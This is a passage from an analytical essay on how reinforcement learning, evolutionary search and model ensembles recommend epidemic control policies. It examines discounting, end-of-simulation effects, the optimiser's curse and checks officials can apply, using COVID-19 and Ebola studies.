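Designers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons. Colas and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning practitioners use it for mathematical convenience, for instance to avoid an infinite sum when there is no final date. Economists also discount future costs, but much less. A rate of 3% a year is a factor of about 0.9994 a week. Few health ministers would publicly defend a factor of 0.95 a week, which implies that preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing 14 deaths a year from now.

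The length of each period matters too. Iannucci and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for both controllers they tested on English data, but applied it daily in one and once every ten days in the other. A patient who needs intensive care 20 days from now counts for 36% as much as one who needs it today in the first controller, and 90% as much in the second. The first controller therefore gave much less weight to preventing later admissions when choosing whether to impose restrictions now.

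Heavy discounting also gives an optimiser less reason to gather information. Eva tested some groups of travellers whose infection rates were uncertain in order to learn more for later decisions. Those tests would have looked like a waste if only that day's infections had counted.

### The end-date problem

Training simulations have to stop at some point, although real epidemics have no end date set in advance. In the Paris study, each simulation lasted a year. If an optimiser treats the last day of the simulation as the end of the epidemic, its policy can let infections grow just before that day.

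An optimiser that scores a fixed period can undervalue restrictions near the end of it, because deaths lag behind infections. Suppose deaths come three weeks after infection and the optimiser counts deaths and economic losses for 52 weeks. A lockdown in week 51 adds to the economic loss, but the deaths it prevents would have occurred in week 54, so they do not affect the score. The policy with the best score therefore lifts all restrictions in the last few weeks, however fast infections are growing. A ministry that followed this policy could start the next year with a large epidemic.

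Colas and colleagues recommend hiding the date from the algorithm by leaving the week number out of the state and not marking the last week as final. Without the week number, the policy cannot depend on how much of the simulation remains. Marking the last week as final would make reinforcement learning leave later penalties out of its estimate. If the week is unmarked, the estimate still includes them, so a state with many infections carries a high estimated penalty even in the last week.

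This remedy does not work for evolutionary search, which scores each policy on its total cost over a whole simulation. That total excludes deaths after the last week whether or not the policy has access to the date. Designers could instead run each simulation for some months beyond the planning period and count the later deaths, or add a penalty for people still infectious at the end. They would then have to decide what the government would do in those extra months, or how large the penalty should be.

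Another approach is to keep moving the end date forward. Iannucci and colleagues' controllers plan 100 days ahead, choose the measures for the next ten days, then plan again from the new situation. The end is always about three months away, so they never reach a final week in which prevention seems pointless. But outcomes more than 100 days away don't affect the current decision, so the controllers can still miss a later wave.

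### Long-term costs that objectives omit

A longer horizon helps only if the objective includes the costs that appear later. Liu and colleagues list the costs counted in six studies that balance health against the economy. The economic costs include lockdown days, lost retail sales and restrictions on movement, but none of the studies has a separate cost for lost schooling, delayed medical care or damage to public trust.

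Children who miss months of school may earn less as adults. An optimiser could in effect ignore this loss, even if its objective included it, because of how it discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week, a loss ten years away counts for about half of one per cent of its full value, whereas with a discount rate of 3% a year it counts for about 74%.

Delayed care raises a similar problem. A patient whose cancer screening is postponed may die years later from a disease the epidemic model does not include. The Paris study measures harm to health only by deaths from COVID-19.

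Public trust is even harder to include, because losing it also changes the epidemic. In the Paris study, policies with few deaths often alternated between lockdown and normal life every week or two. The objective counts the work lost in each lockdown but not the disruption caused by frequent switching. Parents and employers might soon stop following such a schedule. Each lockdown would then reduce transmission less than modelled, and more people would die than predicted.

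Not all of these omissions make optimisers too strict. Some people stay ill for months or years after an infection, so an objective that counts only deaths and short-term sickness understates the benefit of preventing infections. Müller and colleagues say their objective leaves out lasting economic damage, such as people leaving the workforce for good, and that including it could favour shorter, sharper measures over long, moderate ones.

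Officials can take long-term harms into account without measuring them. A minister does not need an estimate of lost lifetime earnings to know that closing a school harms children. But officials have short time horizons too, often set by the next election, and an unmeasured harm is easy to ignore when hospitals are filling up. Adding a rough estimate of the harm to the model's objective would at least let people see it and argue about it.

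### Learned policies against England's measures

Iannucci and colleagues' simulation is one of the few direct comparisons between learned policies and a government's decisions over most of a year, starting in August 2020. Every ten days, two controllers used the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care to choose between four levels of restriction, from none to a full lockdown. One controller set three thresholds for moving between the levels. The other used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Both relied on many simulations with different plausible transmission rates.

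The objective added the number of patients in intensive care to a penalty for restrictions, and each further day of lockdown added a larger penalty than the one before. The researchers tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for restrictions. At 0.2, both controllers resulted in fewer patients in intensive care and a lower objective value than the government's measures. At the higher weights, the controllers tended to avoid strict measures, even when this meant more patients.

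Q-learning had a lower total cost than the threshold rule at the two higher weights and about the same cost at a weight of 0.2. Iannucci and colleagues attribute its advantage to greater flexibility and more efficient use of computing time. The threshold rule's heavy daily discounting may also have contributed.

They say the controllers improved on the government's policy mainly by imposing restrictions slightly earlier and relaxing strict ones somewhat earlier too. This is plausible, because a government that acts while infections are low needs less time to bring them down. The change in timing reduced both the peak and the total number of days patients spent in intensive care, with comparable social and economic harm.

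The comparison favoured the controllers in several ways. Iannucci and colleagues used the same fitted model both to plan the learned policies and to estimate their results. The model closely reproduced the real figures when the researchers entered the government's actual measures, but this check did not test its predictions for other measures.

The model also uses a single transmission rate for each level of restriction throughout the period. But the more infectious Alpha variant spread through England that winter, making the same restrictions less effective. Officials had to respond to this change, which the simulation did not represent separately.

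The learned policies could also move from no restrictions to a full lockdown in one step, with immediate effect. They faced no rebellions in parliament, and compliance did not fall as people tired of the rules. The government was pursuing a wider set of goals than the researchers scored it on. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of objective helped the learned policies, and describe the real decisions as "far from unsophisticated".

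The 300 days ended in June 2021, as the Delta variant was spreading, so the scores leave out most of the next wave. They do not show whether the learned policies would have left England better or worse prepared for it.

### Whether the benefit comes from the optimiser or the model

The England study also tested a simpler Q-learning controller that learned only from the epidemic as it unfolded. It reacted late and weakly, and did worse than the government. It had 800 combinations of patient numbers and restrictions to learn about, but could update its estimates only 30 times in 300 days. The successful controllers needed an epidemic model to try out far more decisions than a real country could.

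Officials may therefore be able to get much of the same benefit from the model alone. A committee that simulated the three policies in the table over eighteen months would see the second wave without an optimiser. Victoria's officials used simulations in this way to plan for new outbreaks. An optimiser also searches through policies that nobody has thought of, such as the late tightening before measures end. How much this search adds depends on how often such policies are both better and practical.

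Researchers could separate the two benefits with an experiment that randomly assigns teams of public health officials to three groups, all managing the same fictional epidemics. The first group would receive only surveillance reports. The second would also have an epidemic model to test their own ideas on, and the third would have the reports, the same model and an optimiser's recommendation. All the teams would know the objective in advance.

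A separate group would write the models that determine what happens in each simulated epidemic, including new variants, fading immunity and vaccines that arrive early, late or never. The researchers would compare deaths and the costs of restrictions after six and eighteen months, then continue each simulation for several years to include later illness and lost schooling. If the teams with only a model did as well as those with an optimiser, governments would have little reason to pay for the optimiser. If the optimiser helped only when the simulated epidemic resembled its own model, its advantage would be least reliable for a new disease, when officials most need help.

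## How models and algorithms bias a recommendation, and whether officials can tell

A policy can perform best in a simulation because it is good or because an error makes it look good. Colas and colleagues warn that both models and algorithms can introduce bias. To check a recommendation, an official needs to divide these sources further, into errors in the data, the structure of the epidemic model, the objective and the search algorithm, because they require different checks.

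### Four sources of error

Data errors include wrong measurements and the wrong estimates that modellers derive from them. In the Paris model, for example, the authorities detected an estimated 4.3% of infections. If they detected twice that share, the same number of reported cases would mean about half as many infections, and the population would be gaining immunity more slowly than the program calculated.

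A model has the wrong structure when its equations leave out something important, however good the data are. In the Paris model, deaths are always 0.5% of the people who have had the disease, whether hospitals are half empty or overwhelmed. A policy that lets a large wave build up therefore scores better than it should. Chen and Zilka describe two wider problems with the models used to train optimisers. Many compartmental models assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and when a compartmental model includes random variation, modellers often do little or nothing to check it against real epidemics.

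Even when every prediction is right, the objective may describe a goal that the government does not have. Montes-Olivas and colleagues optimised lockdowns for two goals in the same simple simulated epidemic. When the goal was to minimise infections with a fixed total amount of restriction, the best policy was a single lockdown of about 20 days at the maximum permitted strength. When the goal was to keep the number of infectious people under a cap with as little restriction as possible, the best policy was a lockdown that began earlier and eased gradually. If a ministry worried about hospital capacity entered the first objective, the program would recommend the wrong lockdown even if it worked correctly.

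Finally, the search algorithm can miss the best policy or favour one type of policy, even with everything else unchanged. One algorithm in the Paris study kept selecting lockdowns after new cases seemed to have stopped.

### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the policy with the best predicted score makes prediction errors more harmful, because policies with overly favourable predictions are the most likely to be selected. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the selected policy will tend to do worse than predicted, even if the predictions are right on average.

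Suppose ten policies would each lead to 20,000 deaths. A model estimates the deaths under each one, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1,000. The ministry picks the policy with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is 1,540 too low, so the ministry expects about 18,460 deaths and gets 20,000.

The size of this gap depends on how many policies the ministry compares:

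| Equally good policies compared | Average number of deaths by which the apparent best looks better than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 560 |
| 3 | 850 |
| 5 | 1,160 |
| 10 | 1,540 |
| 1,000 | 3,240 |

The figures for up to ten policies come from Smith and Winkler's paper, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last row comes from the same calculation. The gap grows slowly with the number of policies, so a committee that compares ten faces almost half the exaggeration of a program that compares a thousand.

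Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the curse does not depend on the policies being equally good. The policy that appears best has an estimate at least as favourable as that of the truly best policy, but its real result is no better. Its estimate must therefore be too favourable by at least as much as the estimate for the truly best policy, and the error in the truly best policy's estimate is zero on average.

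In the example, the ministry's choice does no harm because all ten policies are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is the optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. But the estimate can still lead to a bad decision later. If a minister accepts a harsher policy because it seems to save 1,540 more lives than the present one, the public bears the extra restrictions without any more lives being saved.

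The curse is weaker when the policies really differ, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. Suppose three policies lead to 19,000, 20,000 and 21,000 deaths, with the same random errors as before. The ministry picks the best one 73% of the time. The original paper put the average exaggeration at the equivalent of 220 deaths, but Smith and Winkler corrected the figure to 540 in 2007 after learning of an error in their results.

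The curse is also weaker when errors affect all the policies alike. If a model overstates how deadly the disease is, it will usually overstate deaths under every policy, and none gains much of an advantage. Errors are most dangerous when they differ from policy to policy and are larger for some than for others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains that a more uncertain option can rank above a better one for this reason. Officials know roughly what closing schools does because they have done it before. The prediction for an untried measure could be much further off, in either direction, so an untried measure is more likely to get a very good score by luck.

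Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before running the model, and to pull the least reliable estimates furthest. They call this "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the calculation is

adjusted benefit = estimated benefit × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here the benefit is the number of lives a policy saves compared with an average policy, τ is the standard deviation of the true benefits, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose τ is 1,000. An untried measure has an estimated benefit of 3,000 lives with a σ of 2,000, and a familiar one has an estimated benefit of 2,000 with a σ of 500. The adjusted benefits are 600 and 1,600, so the familiar measure is the better choice. If both estimates were equally reliable, the adjustment would lower them but leave their ranking unchanged.

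As Ben-Haim notes, these distributions are hard to obtain. Nobody has a record of how far past lockdown predictions were from the truth. A ministry can estimate the random variation between simulations and reduce its effect by running more of them, but this won't correct a wrong assumption that every simulation shares.

### Three algorithms on one epidemic

The Paris study compared different algorithms using the same epidemic model and objective. The journal version, by Colas, Hejblum and colleagues, describes the set-up in detail. In each simulation, the epidemic spread for up to three weeks before the program made its first weekly decision.

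The economic cost was lost output. A lockdown left half the workforce idle, and the standard economic formula in the study turns this into a 35% fall in output. Over a full year, that comes to about €150 billion. The program combined this cost with deaths, after putting both on a similar scale:

total cost = (1 − β) × deaths + β × economic loss

A low β therefore gives more weight to health and leads to more lockdown. One sentence in the paper says the reverse, that a higher β lowers the health cost, but the formula and the next sentence contradict it.

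Colas and colleagues compared three main algorithms. The first, deep Q-learning, trained a separate neural network for each value of β. The second was a version of deep Q-learning that trained one network to handle every value. The third was the evolutionary search NSGA-II. All three produced policies as small neural networks of the same design, so any difference came from the training and not from the range of policies the networks could represent. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times.

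No algorithm was best at every death toll. Where deaths were below 1,000, deep Q-learning saved about €20 billion compared with NSGA-II for a similar number of deaths. Where deaths were above 25,000, NSGA-II saved €10–15 billion compared with the others. At the study's prices, €20 billion would pay for about seven weeks of lockdown, so in the simulation, a ministry with only one of these algorithms could have imposed weeks of restrictions for no benefit.

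The algorithms also recommended different kinds of policy. These figures come from four single simulations, each with a different randomly drawn epidemic, so only the large differences mean much:

| Policy | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown all year (deep Q-learning told to consider only deaths) | 3,513 | €155 billion |
| Early lockdown, then short repeated ones (deep Q-learning) | 6,023 | €60 billion |
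| One lockdown of a few weeks after the first wave has grown (NSGA-II) | 41,216 | €13 billion |
| No lockdown | 57,649 | €2 billion |

When deep Q-learning was set to keep deaths low, its policy stopped the repeated lockdowns once infections were low enough and resumed them if a second wave appeared. NSGA-II's policy imposed a lockdown every other week, even when there appeared to be no new cases. Those unnecessary weeks of lockdown probably explain part of the €20 billion.

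The evidence for an overall difference between the algorithms is weaker than these sums suggest. Colas and colleagues made ten statistical comparisons of the complete fronts, and the one between deep Q-learning and the best-trained NSGA-II gave a p-value of 0.045. With ten comparisons, one result this close to the usual limit of 0.05 is not convincing by itself. NSGA-II also gave significantly different results after fifteen times as many simulated weeks of training, and it took about ten hours to run, compared with two for deep Q-learning. An official cannot tell from a recommendation whether the search was finished.

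A single point on the front can also mislead. One NSGA-II policy averaged about 30,000 deaths, which a minister might accept as a compromise. In the simulations, it led to either more than 50,000 deaths or fewer than 1,000, depending on the epidemic. A minister who saw only the average would not know that the policy was a gamble between these two outcomes.

### A schedule that may exploit the model

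All the algorithms found some form of alternating lockdown, but this schedule may succeed because of a questionable assumption. The model assumes that transmission falls in steps over the first four weeks of a lockdown and climbs back by the same steps after it ends. Transmission is almost as low at the third step as at the fourth (the reductions are 1.36 and 1.46 on the model's scale). After a month of lockdown, a government can therefore lift it for a week, lose very little of the effect, and lock down again. This gives nearly the full benefit of a permanent lockdown at half the cost.

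Colas and colleagues took the size of the steps from a model of the French epidemic, but the gradual return is much more doubtful. After two months at home, people might go back to normal within days, and transmission would rise at once. Colas and colleagues suggest that real governments used longer lockdowns for political and practical reasons, but it may also be that weekly lockdowns would not have worked.

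If so, this is a form of the optimiser's curse that is harder to correct, because the error is systematic. Running more simulations would make the ministry more confident in the schedule without reducing the error. Comparing the three algorithms would not have revealed the error either, because they all searched the same model.

### When the choice of algorithm matters

The choice of algorithm seems to make little difference in simple problems. *Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm* (2021) compared an evolutionary search with classical optimal control, which works out the best course of restrictions mathematically. The two methods produced very similar policies from the same starting conditions.

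Montes-Olivas and colleagues also found the same optimum with two methods, using a one-equation model of a growing epidemic that balanced infections against the cost of restrictions. The first method derived conditions that any optimal policy must meet, then adjusted the policy until it met them. The second, their usual approach, gave the whole problem to a standard solver.

Their wider comparison covers six ways of running the lockdown problem in four programming languages. All six took 93 rounds of calculation to reach a solution, and most took about a twentieth of a second. This shows that a health agency can use whichever language it likes, but it is hardly a test of algorithm-induced bias, because all six used the same solver, IPOPT. Montes-Olivas and colleagues say that their findings do not extend to methods such as evolutionary search, and that solvers like IPOPT typically find a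 local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

Algorithms' results can differ more when the model simulates individual people and chance affects every run. In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of two reinforcement learning algorithms on an imaginary town of 1,000 people. Across five scenarios with different supplies of masks and vaccines, four different versions came out best. They ran each setting only three times, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

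### Showing uncertainty with the recommendation

Venugopalan and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, which is that most optimisers are trained as if officials knew exactly how many people were infected and everyone obeyed the rules. In their simulated town, people decide for themselves whether to wear a mask, get vaccinated or go shopping, and about 10% break lockdown. The program sets the dates for starting and ending a lockdown and for vaccinating each of three age groups, and revises them weekly for 100 days.

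To prepare the program for disobedience, they trained it against an opponent that spoils part of each decision:

measure that takes effect = (1 − α) × measure chosen + α × measure chosen by the opponent

With α at 0.1, the opponent controls a tenth of the result and uses it to do as much damage as possible. The program also averages over many slightly different estimates of each action's value to allow for bad measurements. Programs with these features did better than the standard ones when the researchers added errors of 3% or 5% to the infection figures, and about as well when the figures were accurate.

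The paper gives a margin with each recommended date, but the margins do not reliably show how uncertain the dates are. In the basic scenario, where 1% of people are infected at the start, it recommends starting to vaccinate people aged 60 and over on day 3.1, give or take 1.1 days. An official would expect such a margin to widen steadily as the data got worse, but for the working-age group in the same scenario it was 0.7 days with perfect data, 1.0 with 3% error and 0.6 with 5% error.

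The margins also come from one simulated town, so they don't account for the chance that the town is unrealistic. The paper prints identical dates and margins for the scenario with plentiful good masks and the one with plentiful weaker vaccines. This is presumably a copying error, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables couldn't detect it from the numbers.

The order of vaccination is easier to question. The program started with people aged 18 to 59, who move around most, whereas most countries vaccinated older people against COVID-19 first. Venugopalan and colleagues left deaths out of the objective because so few people die in a town of 1,000. They note that deaths stayed under control anyway, and vaccinating the most mobile people first can be a good way to slow a disease. But a health official would want to know whether the program had compared the two strategies on deaths, and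 the program does not explain its choices. The researchers plan to add explanations and have not tested the system with officials.

### Errors that officials could notice

Officials who don't understand the algorithm can still catch an error if the error leads to a strange recommendation. A recommendation to lock down when there are no cases would puzzle a health minister, and so would a rule that closes and reopens schools every week. Officials may also know better than the modellers whether people would follow such a rule.

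A strange recommendation can still be right, though. Tightening restrictions shortly before they end also looks like a mistake, but it can be the best policy. The sensible response is to ask the modellers for the reason. They may be able to show that lifting the lockdown would let a few undetected cases start a new wave, which tells the official why it was extended. Or they may find that the search never included ending the lockdown, in which case they can run it again.

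Officials can sometimes spot mistakes in the documents too. An official who trusted the reversed sentence about β would change β in the wrong direction, and would notice when a setting meant to favour health produced no lockdown. Another mistake, probably a misprint, takes some algebra to spot. Montes-Olivas and colleagues list a cap of 50% on the share of people infectious at one time, but in their model that share peaks at about 16% with no restrictions, so the cap would never require a lockdown.

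A wrong assumption about transmission is much harder to detect, because it can fit all the available data and produce an ordinary recommendation. Suppose cases are doubling every week at the start of an epidemic. In the SIR model, this fits a disease with an infectious period of 7 days and an R₀ of 1.7 as well as one with an infectious period of 14 days and an R₀ of 2.4. The case counts are identical, so officials cannot use them to tell which is right.

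Stopping growth takes a 41% cut in transmission for the first disease and a 58% cut for the second. An optimiser that uses the shorter infectious period might recommend a 50% cut and predict that infections will fall by 46% in four weeks. If the longer period is correct, they will rise by 47%. The official could not have seen the mistake when approving the policy, but it would be obvious a month later if reports arrived reasonably quickly and someone compared them with the prediction.

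The hardest errors for officials to notice are those that favour what they already wanted to do. A minister eager to reopen restaurants has little reason to look for faults in a model's recommendation to reopen them, whether or not the minister tends to trust machines.

### Checks on a single recommendation

Officials can ask modellers for several checks before they act, and none requires a new program.

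The easiest check is to test the recommended policy on new simulations that were not used in the search. This removes the part of the optimiser's curse caused by lucky runs. Modellers should report the full spread of results as well as the average, because a policy that could lead to either 1,000 or 50,000 deaths can have the same average as one that consistently leads to 30,000.

The modellers can then change the assumptions and test the recommendation in two ways. They can keep the recommended policy and simulate the epidemic under the new assumptions, which shows how badly the policy could fail. They can also run the search again to see whether the recommendation changes. In the infectious-period example, the first test would show a growing epidemic, and the second would produce a recommendation for stricter measures.

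The result depends on how far the modellers vary each assumption. The Paris program varied the share of infections detected, but with a standard deviation of only a tenth of its value, so it almost never used a share above 6%, let alone twice the estimate. Modellers also tend to vary the numbers but not the equations. To test the alternating lockdowns, someone would have to rewrite the model so that transmission returned to normal as soon as a lockdown ended.

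Modellers can also test a model on past outbreaks by hiding part of the record, such as the second wave, and checking whether the model predicts it. Memon and colleagues did something similar for EpiWorld, whose learned epidemic model predicted the height of peaks better than rival forecasting methods on data unlike its training data. They also report that policies learned by deep reinforcement learning transfer poorly to a different disease or period, so a ministry should be wary of a policy trained on last year's variant.

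A good forecast is only partly reassuring, because optimisers often recommend measures that governments have not tried. The English study by Iannucci and colleagues had this limitation.

Finally, officials can ask how much better the recommendation is than a simple rule. In the lockdown example from Montes-Olivas and colleagues, 79% of people caught the disease without restrictions. A 20-day lockdown that started at the peak of infections reduced this to 63%, and the optimised lockdown, which started about three days earlier, reduced it to 59%. The simple rule therefore achieved four-fifths of the optimised lockdown's reduction. A ministry might reasonably choose the simple rule if the optimised date depended on doubtful assumptions, although it would still have to predict when infections would peak.

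Comparing a learned policy with a simple rule is of little use if the rule is weak. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in an agent-based model of the United Kingdom, the economic loss was 10% under a learned policy and 38% under a fixed schedule of seven days of work and seven of lockdown. But the schedule ignored the state of the epidemic, while the learned policy could adjust testing, contact tracing and the strength of lockdown every week. A rule that locked down only when infections were high would have been a fairer comparison. Both results also came from the simulator used to train the policy.

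Officials should be more suspicious when an optimised policy performs far better in the model than a well-chosen simple rule. The policy may be excellent, or the optimiser may have exploited a flaw in the model. Modellers can often tell which by changing assumptions one at a time until the advantage disappears. If it disappears when they assume that transmission rebounds quickly after a lockdown, the minister can ask epidemiologists how likely a quick rebound is.

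### How to find out whether officials can tell

Researchers could test whether officials can spot a biased recommendation by planting errors. They would prepare several dozen recommendations for fictional epidemics, and in half of them they would shorten the infectious period, ignore hospital capacity, drop deaths from the objective or stop the search too early. Public health officials would then decide which recommendations to trust. Some officials, chosen at random, would see only the recommendation and its predicted results, and the rest would also see the checks.

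The researchers would have to count the sound recommendations that officials rejected as well as the faulty ones, because an official who rejected everything would also reject every faulty recommendation. If the checks helped officials notice that the infectious period was wrong without making them reject more sound recommendations, ministries should require the checks with every recommendation. If officials still missed the error, the checks would be more useful to independent modellers, who could review the assumptions before the recommendation reached a minister.

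## Whether using many models and algorithms reduces the risk

Colas and colleagues recommend running many models and algorithms on the same problem. How much this helps depends on whether the models and algorithms make different mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose several models predict how many hospital beds a city will need, and the health department takes the average. Every model has the same bias, b, plus an error of its own with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between these individual errors, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

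When the department adds up n errors, the variance of the total contains n terms of size s², one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each pair counted in both orders. Dividing by n² and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Extra models shrink only the last part, (1 − r)/n. If s is 100 beds, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is:

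| Number of models | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.6) | Correlated errors and a shared bias of 50 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| 2 | 71 | 89 | 102 |
| 4 | 50 | 84 | 97 |
| 10 | 32 | 80 | 94 |
| 100 | 10 | 78 | 92 |

Averaging ten models with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by about two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces it by only a fifth, and adding another 90 models hardly helps.

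A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) measured how closely errors matched among models that forecast weekly cases for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combines forecasts from many research teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The average correlation was about 0.60, and it was 0.82 within families when they sorted the models into three. They blame shared methods and data, since most teams relied on reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. They also blame organisers and modellers for rewarding each model's own accuracy, which favours models that resemble one another.

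The formula fits the hub's results fairly well. From April 2020 to November 2021, the median model's error was 87% of the error of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure. If 28 such models had unrelated errors and no shared bias, their average would have about 16% of the naive forecast's error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would have 68%, and the hub's real ensemble had 66%. The close match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the measured errors from forecasts of deaths.

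The best single model scored 67%, so the ensemble was only slightly better. But nobody knew beforehand which model would be best, and a department that picked one at random would probably have done much worse, which is the most practical reason to use an ensemble.

A few models are enough to get most of this benefit. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub into smaller ensembles, using a year of forecasts for five countries. Most of the improvement came with the first four models, and they recommend four to six. Choosing the models with the best recent scores gave no consistent advantage.

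Becker and colleagues also found no clear benefit from mixing types of model, such as compartmental and statistical ones, though they had few single-type ensembles to compare. This seems to contradict Dudley and Eisenberg, but two models of different types can still make the same errors if both are fitted to the same late case reports. Becker and colleagues suggest that differences in data might be a better measure of diversity.

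Adding a model can also make an ensemble less accurate. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that one experimental model raised the error score of some COVID-19 ensembles by up to 50% around December, as pressure on hospitals approached its peak. The official ensemble was rarely the best forecaster, though it typically beat most of the individual models.

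### Seventeen models of one county

Officials cannot tell from forecasts a few weeks ahead which measure to choose. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tested an ensemble on a policy decision from the first months of COVID-19. They described an imaginary American county of 100,000 people, with 180 reported cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020, and asked modellers to compare four plans for its non-essential workplaces. The county could keep them closed until 15 November, reopen them when new cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them at once. Schools stayed closed under every plan.

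Sixteen groups took part with 17 models, most of them compartmental or agent-based. For each plan, they gave a range of probabilities for infections, deaths, the peak number of hospital patients, the chance of a new outbreak and the days of closure. The groups first worked separately, then saw all the results without names, discussed them with an independent facilitator, and ran their models again. Hiding the names made it harder to defer to a famous team.

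The discussion revealed misunderstandings that an average would have hidden. Groups had counted days of closure from different starting dates, so their first answers differed even for the plan in which nothing reopened. The 5% plan originally required cases to fall to 1% of their peak. In several models cases never fell that far, which made the plan almost the same as permanent closure, so the organisers changed the threshold.

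In the second round, the models mostly agreed on the order of the plans but disagreed widely about the size of the differences between them. Staying closed was best for health and reopening at once was worst, with medians of about 8,500 and 48,100 infections in the combined projection. Single models mostly showed less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection, so an official who consulted only one would probably have been overconfident.

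The combined projection also showed a risk that was not visible from the medians alone. The median peak in hospital patients was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak in cases. But the chance of needing more than 200 beds, the county's capacity, was 11% if they stayed closed and 34% if they reopened.

Shea and colleagues had not expected so much agreement on the order of the plans, given how little anyone knew about workplace closures at the time. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the plans ran from strict to loose, and almost any model in which closures reduce contact will rank them that way. The order is also not enough to choose a plan. Staying closed meant 184 days of closure, compared with a median of 96 if workplaces reopened two weeks after the peak. An optimiser that weighs infections against closures needs an estimate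 of how many infections the extra 88 days prevent, and the models' estimates of numbers of this kind differed.

Shea and colleagues later found 84 real counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until mid-November. The median county had 48 deaths, and half of the counties had between 27 and 71. The combined projection for the closed plan had a median of 73 deaths, with the middle half of the distribution between 12 and 228. The match is reasonable, but the projected range was so wide that the real figures were unlikely to fall outside it. The comparison covers only one of the four plans, so it cannot show whether the models correctly estimated the benefit of staying closed.

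### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

When models' predictions vary widely, it can be hard to see that they support the same action. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, forecasts of its size varied so much that people questioned whether models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, rebuilt 37 published models and ran them on the same outbreak, which started with 10 cases in a population of 10,000. Without control measures, the projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases.

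They then compared five measures, assuming each would change its target by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals, where mourners can catch the disease from the body, was the best measure in 22 models. Reducing transmission in the community was best in 10 and among the top two in 33. Measures aimed at hospitals rarely came first.

The 22 votes for safer funerals were far from independent. Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) reported in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a follow-up with the same models, that 17 of the 37 were plain SEIR models with no separate group for hospital patients or funerals, and that all 17 favoured safer funerals. To test a funeral measure in a model without funerals, the researchers had to estimate its effect from the eight models that included both funerals and hospitals. Six of those eight, the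 most detailed of the 37, favoured reducing transmission in the community instead.

The 2017 paper by Li and colleagues also estimates that officials could expect 11% fewer cases if they could learn which model was right before choosing a measure. Most of that gain would come from learning the right model structure, such as whether to represent funerals separately. Learning whether the outbreak would be large or small, which had dominated the public debate, would reduce cases by only about 1%.

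These rankings do not account for cost. In the follow-up, Li, Ferrari and colleagues gave the measures different costs and limited the budget. The best choice then depended on the budget and each measure's cost-effectiveness, as well as on the epidemic model. Even if all 37 models agreed on the most effective measure, they could still be a poor guide for a health ministry that could not afford it.

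In *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, each model ranks the control measures and a voting rule picks the winner, as in an election. This avoids comparing case numbers from models that represent the disease differently. The paper tested four rules on the Ebola models and on four models of foot-and-mouth disease, and every rule chose the same measure as averaging the projections did. However, when 17 models rely on the same estimate, their votes are not independent, and no voting rule can correct for that.

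### The Scenario Modeling Hub's record

The largest test of policy ensembles comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which built partly on the county exercise. In each round, the organisers consult health officials and set out several scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Teams then project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for three months to a year. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022, with four to nine teams in each.

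The combined projection came first in 19 of 42 comparisons, more often than any single model, and in the top three in 39. Its ranges were meant to contain 95% of weekly case counts but contained 79%, compared with 40% for the median single model. Combining the models therefore corrected much, but not all, of their overconfidence.

These results cover only the scenarios and weeks that stayed close to reality, which were 31% of the total. Variants that the scenarios had not anticipated disrupted half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Even in the weeks included, the combined projection correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level only 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It predicted only 24% of the increases, which are when officials most need a warning.

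The hub's projections were worst for the Delta wave of 2021, missing its timing and size even though the scenarios had included roughly the right transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. If most teams expected protection to last longer, they shared a bias that averaging their projections would not remove.

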